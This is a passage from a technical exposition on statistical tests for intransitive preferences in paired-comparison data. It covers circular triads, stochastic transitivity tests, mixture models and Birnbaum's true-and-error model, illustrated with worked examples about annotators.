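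The chance level is also less clear with ties, because we must decide how often a guesser would declare one. Iida shows how much this can vary in the analytic hierarchy process, which records preferences on a scale with 17 values, only one of which is a tie. A random pick therefore gives a tie with probability 1/17. This rises to 1/9 if the even numbers are left out, and to 1/3 if the three outcomes are treated as equally likely. If the tie probability is t, a triad is circular with probability (1 − t)³/4, so the three assumptions give about 21%, 18% and 7%. The annotator's own tie rate seems a better value for t than any of these.

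Iida proposes removing ties before testing. If two tied items have the same results against every other item, Iida merges them. Otherwise, the decision maker reconsiders the choices, and if that fails, Iida drops one of the items. This may help someone who needs a ranking, but it is a poor way to study cycles because asking people to reconsider can remove the choices we want to explain.

### Do some people produce more cycles than others?

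Researchers asked early on whether the number of cycles depends on the person or the items. In *Dimensions of Response Consistency in Paired Comparisons*, Sadacca (1962) had people judge twelve sets of pairs, six for preference and six for similarity, made up of colours, verbal material, and designs or figures. Using factor analysis, he found that people who produced many circular triads in one set also did so in the others to a considerable degree, and he concluded that inconsistency is partly a general trait. But motivation also seemed to have an important influence, so part of what looks like a trait may be how much effort someone was willing to make. Sadacca also wanted longer sets of pairs to make the measure more sensitive and reliable.

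Hendel (1977) had 276 high school students and 358 college students complete three sets of 190 pairs, covering vocational needs, preferences in a mate, and food. Each set paired 20 items, which form 1,140 triads, and random choices would make 285 of these circular on average. Hendel compared each person's total number of circular triads with the number containing each item, to see whether a few confusing items accounted for most of the cycles. He concluded instead that circularity relates to differences between people, although its overall level differed between the three sets.

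Those two findings are compatible because a difficult set of items can raise everyone's count while the same people still have the highest and lowest counts. Item counts can still help locate a problem within one person's choices. In the dog's data, meat and apple each appear in four of the five cycles, which points to the choice between them as the problem. *Circular triad distributions with applications to complete paired comparisons data*, a doctoral thesis, derives the mean and variance of such counts for one item across judges.

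The trait looks weaker over longer periods. *Paired comparisons intransitivity* (1979) reports on students who took the Minnesota Importance Questionnaire twice, two years apart. The correlation between their two circularity scores was 0.34 for the 235 who began in eighth grade and 0.44 for the 175 who began in tenth, so one score accounts for 12% to 19% of the variation in the other. Two years is a long time at that age, and these figures don't show how stable an adult's score would be over a few weeks.

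Even if a person's number of cycles is stable, the cycles themselves may differ. For *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior*, Tucker (1972) gave a group of people five questionnaires on two occasions and looked for circular triads that recurred. He found evidence of stable cycles in only one person, on one questionnaire. One of the questionnaires had 15 statements about Vietnam, which make 455 triads, so there were many chances for a cycle to recur. Tucker also tested whether cycles simply reflect inconsistency, by relating them to changes in people's answers between the two occasions. The results supported this explanation for three of the five questionnaires.

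In *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, Peterson and Brown (1998) asked people to choose among goods and sums of money. The data supported transitivity, and individual preference orders were highly reliable. In *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison*, Brown and Peterson (2009) used five studies to assess the reliability of people's choices and described a procedure for isolating an individual's inconsistent choices.

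Consistency can also change within a session. In *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, respondents became faster and more consistent as they worked through a random sequence of pairs, apparently because they were refining initially vague preferences. An annotator who has made 20 choices may therefore seem less consistent than an equally careful one who has made 200. Two annotators' counts are comparable only if they judged the same items and had a similar amount of practice.

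## Testing weak and strong stochastic transitivity

A cycle count does not distinguish an annotator who would pick C over A 19 times in 20 from one who would do so 11 times in 20. If the annotator judges each pair many times, we can estimate the probability of each choice and test whether these probabilities are transitive. *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) defines the three main versions of stochastic transitivity.

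Suppose an annotator chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires P(A over C) to be at least 1/2;
- moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) requires it to be at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C);
- strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

The condition must hold for every three items in the set, whichever of them we call A, B and C.

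An annotator might choose A over B with probability 0.8, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.75. These probabilities satisfy WST and MST because 0.75 is above both 0.5 and 0.7, but they violate SST because 0.75 is below 0.8. The table keeps the first two probabilities fixed and varies the third.

| P(A over C) | WST | MST | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
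| 0.75 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

WST depends only on which item in each pair wins more often, so a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. MST and SST also depend on the size of each majority. If we drew the three probabilities at random between 0 and 1, they would satisfy WST three quarters of the time, MST half the time and SST a quarter of the time.

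### Which models imply which condition

The Bradley–Terry model implies SST. If A scores above B and B above C, then A's lead over C is the sum of the other two leads, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger lead means a higher probability of being chosen. If A is chosen over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.7, SST requires only that A be chosen over C with probability at least 0.8. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 0.90, and Thurstone's older model, which uses the normal curve instead of the Bradley–Terry formula, predicts 0.91.

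Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show that some choices satisfy SST but fit no model that turns score differences into probabilities, whatever curve it uses. Their example has four cars with fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, ranked in the same order for comfort. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise tends to choose the more comfortable one. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, so car 1's score lead over car 2 must be larger than car 3's over car 4. Adding car 2's lead over car 3 to both shows that car 1's lead over car 3 must be larger than car 2's over car 4. But the buyer picks car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 over car 4 every time. The rule resembles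 a lexicographic semiorder but produces no cycle, because both attributes rank the cars in the same order. A poor Bradley–Terry fit is therefore weak evidence of cycles.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes what each condition allows. SST holds if the choice probabilities depend only on the two items' scores, and raising an item's score always raises its chance of being chosen. MST and WST also allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others, so that each probability depends on the gap in scores divided by the difficulty of the pair. Under MST, difficulties behave like distances, so the difficulty of comparing A with C is at most the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C. Under WST, each pair can have any difficulty. (Si's versions of SST and MST add some rules for ties.) In all three cases the item with the higher score is chosen more often, so there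 is a single underlying order.

Someone with transitive preferences can fail SST because some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose response A is response B with one typing error corrected, and C is a different response of about the same quality. An annotator who always ranks them A, B, C might pick A over B 99% of the time, because the only difference makes A plainly better. Comparing either one with C means weighing many differences, so they might pick B over C only 55% of the time and A over C only 56% of the time. SST would require them to pick A over C at least 99% of the time. Si gives the example of laptops, where two that differ only in colour are easier to compare than two with different operating systems, speeds and storage.

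Pooled choices can fail SST even if each person always follows a fixed ranking. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, participants together chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Fixed rankings would produce exactly these figures if 58% of people ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% ranked fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16% ranked fruit snacks first and KitKat last. A test of SST therefore needs repeated choices from one annotator, and even these could fail SST if the annotator's ranking changes over time.

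It also needs many of those choices. To show that the annotator in the first example fails SST, we must establish that 0.75 is below 0.8, and a gap of that size reaches significance only with about 380 choices per pair. Haddenhorst and colleagues study procedures that keep collecting choices until they can decide, with fixed error rates, whether MST or SST holds. They prove that in the worst case such a procedure needs an infinite number of choices on average, because no amount of data can separate two equal probabilities from two that differ very slightly. WST compares each probability only with one half, so it avoids this problem if we can assume that none of them is too close to one half.

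Annotators who rate how much better one item is than another provide more information per choice. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test whether such ratings fit differences between item scores. Suppose an annotator rates A 2 points better than B, B 1 point better than C, and A only 1 point better than C. Going round the triad from A to B to C and back to A, the ratings add up to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, whereas differences between scores would add up to zero. Singh and Davidov call such a triad cyclical, even though the annotator prefers A to both of the others and B to C. In their simulations, the new tests had much more power than one using Kendall and Babington Smith's count. But the new tests check a condition even stricter than SST, so a result can be significant without a preference cycle.

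### Why separate tests for each pair fall short

WST must hold for every triad at once, so a test with five items has to rule out 20 possible cycles, two for each of the 10 triads. Some researchers have tested only the cycle they predicted. As *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out, failing to find that cycle has no bearing on whether WST holds, since any of the other 19 could be present.

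Looking for cycles in the majorities without a statistical test is no better. If an annotator is indifferent between three items and judges each pair an odd number of times, the majorities form a cycle one time in four, however many choices we collect.

Other researchers have run a binomial test on each pair to see whether the proportion differs from one half. With ten pairs tested at the 5% level, an annotator who chooses at random has up to a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but Regenwetter and colleagues warn that power then falls rapidly as the number of items grows. With 20 choices per pair and ten pairs, the correction raises the majority needed in a one-sided test from 15 to 17. Suppose an annotator favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.75. All three majorities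 would reach 15 in 24% of experiments, but 17 in only 1%.

Separate tests of each pair keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% if a study has a single triad and the researcher reports a violation only when all three majorities are significant and form a cycle. With more items, the triads share pairs and there is no simple way to combine the results, so we need to test all the pairs jointly.

### Why the joint test uses a chi-bar-square distribution

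A joint test compares the fit of the observed proportions with the best fit that WST allows. If the observed majorities already form a ranking, the two fits are equal and no test is necessary. If they do not, we try every possible order of the items. For each order, we move the majorities that disagree with it back to one half, and we keep the order for which this costs least. Moving a proportion x back to one half costs

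D(x) = 2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))],

where n is the number of choices for that pair. The total cost for the best order is the likelihood-ratio statistic. It works like Slater's index, except that overturning a large majority costs more than overturning a narrow one.

For example, the adviser who kept changing her meeting place chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 20 times out of 30. Moving any one of these proportions to one half is enough to remove the cycle, so the statistic is D(2/3), which is 3.4 for n = 30.

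This figure should be compared with a chi-bar-square distribution, which is a mixture of chi-square distributions, rather than with an ordinary chi-square. The ordinary chi-square applies when the null hypothesis fixes a probability at a particular value, so that deviations in both directions count against it. WST only sets a limit on the probability. If the true probability for the decisive pair is exactly at that limit, one half, then half of all samples will fall on the permitted side and give a statistic of zero. In the other half, the statistic will follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The 5% critical value for this mixture is 2.71, compared with 3.84 for the ordinary chi-square. If we treat the adviser's choices as independent, her 3.4 is significant under the mixture but not under the ordinary chi-square.

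Larger sets are harder to test because the weights in the mixture depend on the shape of the region that WST permits. For five items, this region consists of 120 of the 1,024 equal blocks that make up the ten-dimensional space of probabilities, and the blocks meet along many edges and corners. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, derived the most conservative weights for WST and found that most of the violations Tversky had reported were no longer significant. Davis-Stober (2009) later developed a way to find the weights near a particular estimate. Resampling the data instead is not safe, since Si notes for a related test that the standard bootstrap fails at edges and corners.

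*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* applied Davis-Stober's method to 54 sets of choices, from 18 people who each judged three sets of five gambles. WST failed significantly in three of the 54, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Two of those three had only two majority cycles each, while three other sets of choices had four cycles each and still fitted WST well. This is presumably because the number of cycles doesn't reflect how narrow the majorities are.

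### Bayesian tests and software

A Bayesian test measures how far the data shift the odds that WST holds. A simple version starts by treating all values of each choice probability as equally likely, which gives WST a prior probability of 75% for three items and 11.7% for five. If an annotator picks A over B w times and B over A l times, the posterior for P(A over B) is a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1. We can then draw thousands of sets of probabilities from these posteriors, with one probability per pair, and count how many sets satisfy WST.

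For the adviser, only about 10% satisfy WST. The odds have moved from 3 to 1 in favour of WST to almost 9 to 1 against it. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives a Bayes factor of about 26 to 1 against WST.

Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) developed a general Bayesian method for problems like this. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, it can in principle handle any model whose inequalities the researcher can write out in full. They object, though, that Myung and his co-authors did not include a mixture of transitive orders when using the method to compare explanations of Tversky's data. A Bayes factor compares only the models we choose, and it also depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, choice probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 are equally plausible, which may not suit annotators who find most pairs easy.

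The beta calculation takes a few lines of code in any statistics language, but the chi-bar-square test takes more work. For the 54 sets of gamble choices, Regenwetter and colleagues combined a standard optimisation routine in MATLAB with Davis-Stober's method, and they mention developing a public-domain package for related tests.

### Testing for positive evidence of WST

The classical tests above take WST as the null hypothesis, so an annotator who makes only a few choices will nearly always pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes the failure of WST as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is positive evidence that the annotator's choice probabilities follow an order.

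The statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest cycle. For each triad, we take the proportions of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle in this direction needs all three to be at least one half, so we add up D(x) for any that are lower. A cycle in the opposite direction needs all three to be at most one half, so we add up D(x) for any that are higher. The smaller sum is the triad's distance from a cycle, and the test statistic T is the smallest distance among all the triads. We reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T is above about 4.23. The threshold is 2.95 at the 10% level and 7.29 at the 1% level.

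Suppose an annotator judges each pair 20 times and chooses A over B in 0.8 of cases, B over C in 0.8 and A over C in 0.9. The proportions for A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Raising the 0.1 to one half gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 14.7, and lowering both 0.8s to one half gives 15.4 (7.7 for each). T is the smaller value, 14.7, which is strong support for WST. If the annotator's original proportions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 instead, the two statistics are 3.3 and 1.6, so T is 1.6. The majority choices still rank A above B and B above C, with A above C, but the data do not establish WST.

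The critical value comes from the null case that is hardest to tell apart from WST, in which the annotator always picks C over A but tosses a coin on the other two pairs. In large samples, T is then zero a quarter of the time, follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom half the time, and one with two degrees of freedom the remaining quarter. Toyoda proves that the same critical value works for any number of items. The test needs no correction for the number of triads, because it rejects the null only if every triad is far enough from a cycle.

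The next table applies the three methods to 20 choices per pair. Its last two rows contain majority cycles.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Statistic with WST as the null (5% value 2.71) | Toyoda's T (5% value 4.23) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 | 14.7 | 2,700 to 1 for WST |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 for WST |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.5 to 1 against |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 7.7 | 0 | 280 to 1 against |

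In the two middle rows, neither classical test reaches significance, so the honest conclusion is that the annotator has not made enough choices.

Toyoda's theory is asymptotic (it holds as the number of choices grows), and the paper's simulations start at 100 choices per pair. For fewer choices, we can calculate the error rate directly for the annotator who tosses a coin on two pairs. T exceeds 4.23 in 4.8% of samples with 20 choices per pair, but in 12% with four. The critical value therefore seems usable at 20 choices per pair, though we checked only this case.

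Power is a bigger problem with five items. If an annotator chooses the better item in every pair with probability 0.75, a test with 20 choices per pair will establish WST about 57% of the time for three items and less than 6% of the time for five. Testing five items is practical only for very consistent annotators. With a probability of 0.9, the test establishes WST about 93% of the time.

The procedure of Haddenhorst and colleagues, designed for dueling bandits, can test the same null hypothesis. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm compares items two at a time and chooses which pair to compare next. Once one item in a pair is far enough ahead, the procedure draws an arrow from it to the other. It accepts WST once the missing arrows could not create a cycle, whichever way they point, and reports a violation if the existing arrows already contain one. This can save many choices, because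 the last few pairs often cannot affect the result.

The drawback is that the researcher must assume every choice probability differs from one half by more than a known amount, h. Toyoda set h to 0.04 for comparison. With three items and a 5% error rate, one item then needs a lead of at least 23 choices before the procedure draws an arrow, so 20 choices per pair are too few to produce one. If we could assume that no pair was closer than 70 to 30, a lead of five or six would be enough, but we would need to know a lot about the annotator to justify that assumption.

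The assumption fails if the annotator is indifferent between some of the items. In Toyoda's simulations with two coin-toss pairs, the older procedure's false-positive rate rose well above 5% as the number of choices grew, because even a fair coin eventually produces a lead of 23. Toyoda's test stayed close to 5%. Only one of the four possible results for the two coin-toss pairs completes the cycle, so with unlimited choices the older procedure would wrongly accept WST three times in four. When the assumption held, the older procedure generally had more power if the better item in every pair won 55% of the time, but Toyoda's test reached high power sooner if it won 65% of the time, particularly with 15 items. Since annotators may well be indifferent between some items, Toyoda's test is the safer choice for their data.

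### What a rejection of WST means

If a test with WST as the null hypothesis is significant, we can conclude that the annotator's choice probabilities do not follow any single order. For any order of the items, the annotator favours the lower item in at least one pair or has no preference between two items that the order ranks differently. No set of scores can therefore predict, for every pair, which item the annotator will choose more often. This rules out the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models for these items, as well as Si's models in which some pairs are harder to compare than others. With more than three items, the joint test does not identify the triad responsible.

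The conclusion also depends on assuming that the choices are independent and that each probability stays the same throughout. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, WST under forced choice amounts in practice to a ranking without ties, which is a stronger requirement than transitivity.

A significant result also does not show that the annotator ever held a cyclic preference, since transitive preferences that change, like the adviser's, can violate WST too.

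## Telling slips, changing preferences and cyclic preferences apart

Researchers use two main models to explain an annotator's choice probabilities. In the mixture model of Regenwetter and colleagues, all variation in choices comes from preferences that change from one choice to the next. In Birnbaum and colleagues' true-and-error model, preferences stay fixed within a session, and any variation within the session comes from errors. The two models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

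### The mixture model and the triangle inequality

In the mixture model, an annotator draws a new ranking of the items at random for each choice, with some rankings more likely than others, and picks whichever item that ranking puts higher. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. Every ranking is transitive, and the annotator never makes an error.

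The adviser who picks the nearest meeting place fits this description. She uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, so her choices violate WST even though each ranking is transitive.

To find out which probabilities a mixture can produce, take any ranking of three items and count how many of these statements are true: A is above B, B is above C, C is above A. They can't all be true, because they would form a cycle, and they can't all be false, because that would form the opposite cycle. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true. The average count over any mixture of rankings must lie between 1 and 2, and this average is the sum of the three choice probabilities:

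1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. The first adviser's three probabilities are 2/3 each and add up to exactly 2, the maximum allowed, so they satisfy it even though they violate WST. The second adviser's probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which satisfy WST but violate the triangle inequality because they add up to 2.1. Neither condition therefore implies the other.

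Five items form ten triads, each with an upper and a lower limit, giving 20 triangle inequalities. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, if the probabilities for up to five items satisfy all the triangle inequalities, some mixture of rankings can produce them. This is no longer true with six items, because the probabilities can contain a contradiction that appears in no single triad.

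Suppose the items are A, B, C, X, Y and Z. An annotator always picks X over B and C, Y over A and C, and Z over A and B, and tosses a coin for every other pair. Every triad satisfies the inequality, but no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put X above B and Y above A. A ranking that also put A above X and B above Y would contain a cycle, with A above X, X above B, B above Y and Y above A. The same argument applies to any two of the statements "A is above X", "B is above Y" and "C is above Z", so each ranking can make at most one of them true. Their probabilities in a mixture therefore add up to at most 1, but here each has a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

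A complete list of constraints has 910 entries for six items, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. Some algorithms check whether a mixture can produce a particular set of probabilities without using the full list, but most of the studies that Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed used five items or fewer.

They tested the inequalities jointly with a chi-bar-square distribution, as in the test of WST. To estimate the power of their test, they simulated data from 1,000 sets of probabilities that no mixture of rankings can produce. With five items and 20 choices per pair, the test rejected the mixture model in 76.6% of cases.

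### Why choice proportions are not enough

Even with unlimited data, satisfying the triangle inequality does not prove that an annotator's preferences were transitive. Birnbaum (2011) shows this with invented data in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. The table gives two of his examples, in which an annotator judges all three pairs once in each of 100 repetitions.

| Choices | First annotator | Second annotator |
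|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking CAB | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking BCA | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| *Total for A over B* | 66 | 66 |
| *Total for B over C* | 67 | 66 |
| *Total for C over A* | 67 | 66 |

The first annotator never produces a cycle and the second always does, yet their choice proportions are almost identical. Both sets of proportions violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and satisfy the triangle inequality. The power simulation does not cover the second annotator, because all 1,000 alternatives it simulated lay outside the range of proportions that mixtures of rankings can produce.

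Cyclic preferences can even satisfy both conditions. In a later example, Birnbaum describes someone who has one cyclic preference a third of the time, has the opposite one a third of the time, and follows a ranking the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out, so the choice proportions look like those of someone who usually follows the ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also explain their data, but they argue that their model is simple and fits so many data sets perfectly that any rival has to meet a very high standard. This is a fair reason to start with transitive preferences, but the second annotator's proportions would fit their model just as well. To tell the two annotators apart, we need to know which choices occurred together. Birnbaum notes that the surviving data from Tversky's experiment do not include this information.

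### How errors can imitate a cyclic preference

Someone with a single, stable ranking can violate the triangle inequality. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B and B above C, but makes errors on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. This person picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9 and C over A with probability 0.3. These add up to 2.1, which is above the inequality's limit of 2.

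These are exactly the second adviser's figures. Regenwetter and colleagues say that she is the only adviser whose rationality is in doubt, but she may just have a ranking and find the choice between A and C difficult.

If the error rates on the three pairs are e₁, e₂ and e₃, in the same order, the sum is 2 − e₁ − e₂ + e₃. Errors therefore push the sum above 2 only if the error rate for A against C is larger than the other two combined. This is probably uncommon, but it could happen if A and C differ in more ways than the neighbouring items do.

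With the same error rates, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24.3%. The opposite cycle has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.7%. In total, 25% of triads are circular, the same share as if the annotator had tossed a coin for each choice, but the first cycle is about 35 times as common as the second.

Some researchers have treated an imbalance between the two opposite cycles as evidence of cyclic preferences, because random responses should produce both equally often. Birnbaum's error rates are a counterexample to this reasoning. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* adds that comparing the two counts can favour a theory even if the cycle it predicts hardly ever occurs, as long as the opposite cycle is rarer still. Equal counts do not rule out cyclic preferences, since someone could hold one cyclic preference in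 some sessions and the opposite one in others.

The more common direction of cycles can reverse even if nobody has cyclic preferences. Birnbaum discusses an experiment by Day and Loomes, who observed 10 cycles in one direction and 4 in the other. When they divided the chances of winning by four, the counts became 3 and 14. Birnbaum calculates that 100 people who share one ranking and make errors 20% of the time would produce about 13 cycles in the first direction and 3 in the second. If the lower chances made them reverse their ranking, the counts would be about 3 and 13.

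### The true-and-error model step by step

In the true-and-error model, preferences can change between sessions but not within one, so error rates can be estimated from repeated choices within a session. Each choice has a fixed probability of being an error, which can differ between pairs, and errors are independent. The three preferences in a triad may or may not be transitive.

Start with a single pair that the annotator sees twice per session. Whichever item they prefer, a response reversal requires an error on one presentation and a correct choice on the other. This can happen in two ways, so the reversal rate r is

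r = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

Suppose that in 100 sessions an annotator picks A both times in 65, picks B both times in 17 and reverses in 18. The reversal rate of 18% gives an error rate, e, of 10%. We can then estimate p, the share of sessions in which they prefer A. Under the model, the rate of picking A twice exceeds the rate of picking B twice by (2p − 1)(1 − 2e). Here the difference is 0.48, so p is 0.8. The annotator chose A only 74% of the time because errors move the proportion towards one half.

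These data can also contradict the model. If the model is right, reversals from A to B should be about as common as reversals from B to A. A large difference would suggest another cause, such as a change of mind during the session.

We then fit all three pairs together. They allow eight patterns of preference, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. To predict how often a particular set of choices will occur, we calculate, for each pattern, the chance of the errors that would turn it into those choices. We multiply this chance by the pattern's probability, then add up the eight results.

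Someone with the ranking ABC and Birnbaum's error rates produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 24% of single passes. To produce it twice in one session, they must make an error on A against C both times and no other errors. The probability of this is 0.9² × 0.9² × 0.3², or 6%. Someone who really had that cyclic preference would produce the cycle twice with a probability of 0.9² × 0.9² × 0.7², or 32%. Cycles that recur within a session are therefore much stronger evidence of a cyclic preference than cycles that appear once.

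Presenting three pairs twice has 64 possible results. A computer program finds the three error rates and eight pattern probabilities that best fit the observed counts. Because the pattern probabilities must add up to 1, the model has ten free values to explain 63 independent frequencies, so it can fail to fit them in many ways.

If the model fits, we set the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns to zero and fit it again. A much worse fit means that errors and changes of ranking between sessions cannot explain the data. Birnbaum compares the change in the likelihood-ratio statistic with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom (1% critical value 9.21). Since a probability can't go below zero, the boundary problem from the WST test arises here too, so the ordinary chi-square should be conservative. For small samples, he simulates the distribution instead.

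Thirty sessions are too few to fill 64 cells, so Birnbaum also combined each participant's results from four similar triads, which gave 120 observations per person. Combining them makes the estimates more stable but treats the four triads as if they had the same error rates.

### Data on which the two analyses disagree

To illustrate the disagreement, Birnbaum uses another invented annotator, who judges three pairs once in each of 200 repetitions. The table compares the counts with the predictions of three models. The first assumes independent choices, as the mixture analysis does. The other two are true-and-error models, one with a cyclic preference and one without.

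| Choices | Observed | Independent choices | Errors, with a cyclic preference | Errors, rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC | 25 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 49.3 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 71 | 55.0 | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| Ranking ACB | 39 | 26.8 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Ranking CAB | 24 | 38.1 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
| Ranking BAC | 6 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Ranking BCA | 18 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 11 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
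| Ranking CBA | 6 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

The annotator picks A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 59.5% of the time. These proportions add up to 1.99, below the limit of 2, so they satisfy the triangle inequality and count as transitive in the mixture analysis. But if the choices were independent, the more common cycle would occur about 55 times, and it occurs 71 times. The chi-square for independence over all eight rows is 26.7, which exceeds the 1% critical value of 13.3. Adding cyclic preferences to the mixture does not improve the fit, because under independence the three choice probabilities determine all eight predictions.

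The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly, with a chi-square of 0.1, if the annotator has the cyclic preference in 66% of repetitions and the ranking ACB in the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. When Birnbaum allowed only rankings, he could not get the chi-square below 32.8. The version in the table comes close to that value and requires an error rate of 50% on A against C.

This annotator judges each pair only once per repetition, which gives too few frequencies to estimate all ten values of the full model. Birnbaum's solution with a cyclic preference therefore assumes that only two patterns occur. Having the annotator judge each pair more than once per repetition would make that assumption unnecessary.

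### A quick check with the reversal rate

When there are too few sessions for the full analysis, we can compare the share of circular triads with the reversal rate. If an annotator has a ranking and the same error rate e on every pair, the share of circular triads is e(1 − e) and the reversal rate is 2e(1 − e), so the first should be half the second.

The ranking can change between sessions without affecting this result, because every ranking gives the same rate of circular triads. In another of Birnbaum's invented data sets, the counts are close to what the adviser would produce if she used one of her three rankings throughout each repetition and made errors 15% of the time. Cycles appear in 27 of the 200 repetitions, or 13.5%, and the formula predicts 12.75%. If she drew a new ranking for every choice and never made an error, a third of the repetitions would contain a cycle.

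If the circular-triad rate c is more than half the reversal rate, we can estimate the share of sessions, q, in which the annotator has a cyclic preference:

q = (c − r/2)/(1 − 2r).

With a reversal rate of 18% and a circular-triad rate of 25%, q is 0.16/0.64, or 25%.

The check gives a false alarm if errors are concentrated on the choice between the best and worst items. With error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, the average reversal rate is 26%, so we would expect 13% of triads to be circular. In fact 25% are, and the formula would wrongly estimate that the annotator has a cyclic preference in a quarter of sessions.

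If errors are concentrated on close pairs, the check can miss real cyclic preferences. In the earlier example, with error rates of 15% between neighbours and zero on A against C, a ranking produces cycles in only 2.25% of triads, but half the average reversal rate is 8.5%. Even if the annotator had a cyclic preference in 5% of sessions, the total cycle rate would stay below 6%, which is still under 8.5%, so the check would not detect it.

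An annotator who remembers and repeats a mistaken answer can also cause a false alarm, because they make fewer reversals than the model predicts and their circular-triad rate therefore looks too high. If an annotator is close to guessing, the check is uninformative, because about half of repeated choices are reversals and about a quarter of triads are circular whatever the annotator prefers.

The reduced design with five triads provides 20 passes through a triad and 30 repeated pairs per annotator. At a 10% error rate, we would expect 1.8 cycles and 5.4 reversals, too few to compare for one annotator. The comparison works better on totals across many annotators, whose error rates can differ as long as each annotator's rate is the same on every pair.

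### Are repeated choices independent?

The mixture analysis assumes that all choices are independent, while the true-and-error model assumes only that errors are. An annotator's first answer to a pair helps predict their second if they keep the same preference for a whole session, but not if they draw a new ranking for each choice.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* defends assuming independence partly on practical grounds. Twenty choices on each of ten pairs have 2²⁰⁰ possible outcomes, far too many to analyse without simplifying assumptions. Birnbaum answers that researchers should test for independence instead of relying on filler trials to ensure it.

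He describes someone whose preferences among five gambles drift during a study, as differences in the chance of winning gradually matter less to them. Their ranking starts as ABCDE, becomes BCADE, then DCEBA, and ends as EDCBA. Apart from errors, they always choose transitively, but their choices at nearby times are more alike than those at distant times.

Birnbaum found this kind of dependence in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 participants, two repetitions tended to agree less the further apart they were in time. If time made no difference, the chance of 15 or more participants showing this tendency would be 0.4%.

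He later developed tests for individual participants. A program shuffles a participant's answers to each pair across sessions, which preserves the choice proportions but removes any pattern over time. It does this 10,000 times, then checks whether the link between reversals and the gap between sessions is unusually strong in the real data compared with the shuffled data. A second test checks whether the number of reversals varies unusually from one pair of sessions to another.

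Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, object that these tests have unknown false-positive rates and that their results do not replicate within the same participant. They point out that Birnbaum cited a test with known properties, by Smith and Batchelder, but did not use it. They report that Regenwetter and colleagues' data pass that test.

*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) notes that Cha and colleagues concede one of Birnbaum's main points, that methods based on choice proportions misdiagnose some of his invented examples. Birnbaum says his test is slightly conservative about false positives, because a result with p = 0.05 in the test came out at 0.047 in their simulations. He also reports violations of independence in the other gamble sets from the same study.

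His 2021 experiment allows a more direct comparison. Participants reversed 13.5% of their choices within sessions and 18.1% between sessions. The two rates should be equal if choices are independent, but they differed significantly. This result and the earlier pattern over time make full independence hard to defend for experiments of this kind, even if one doubts the permutation tests.

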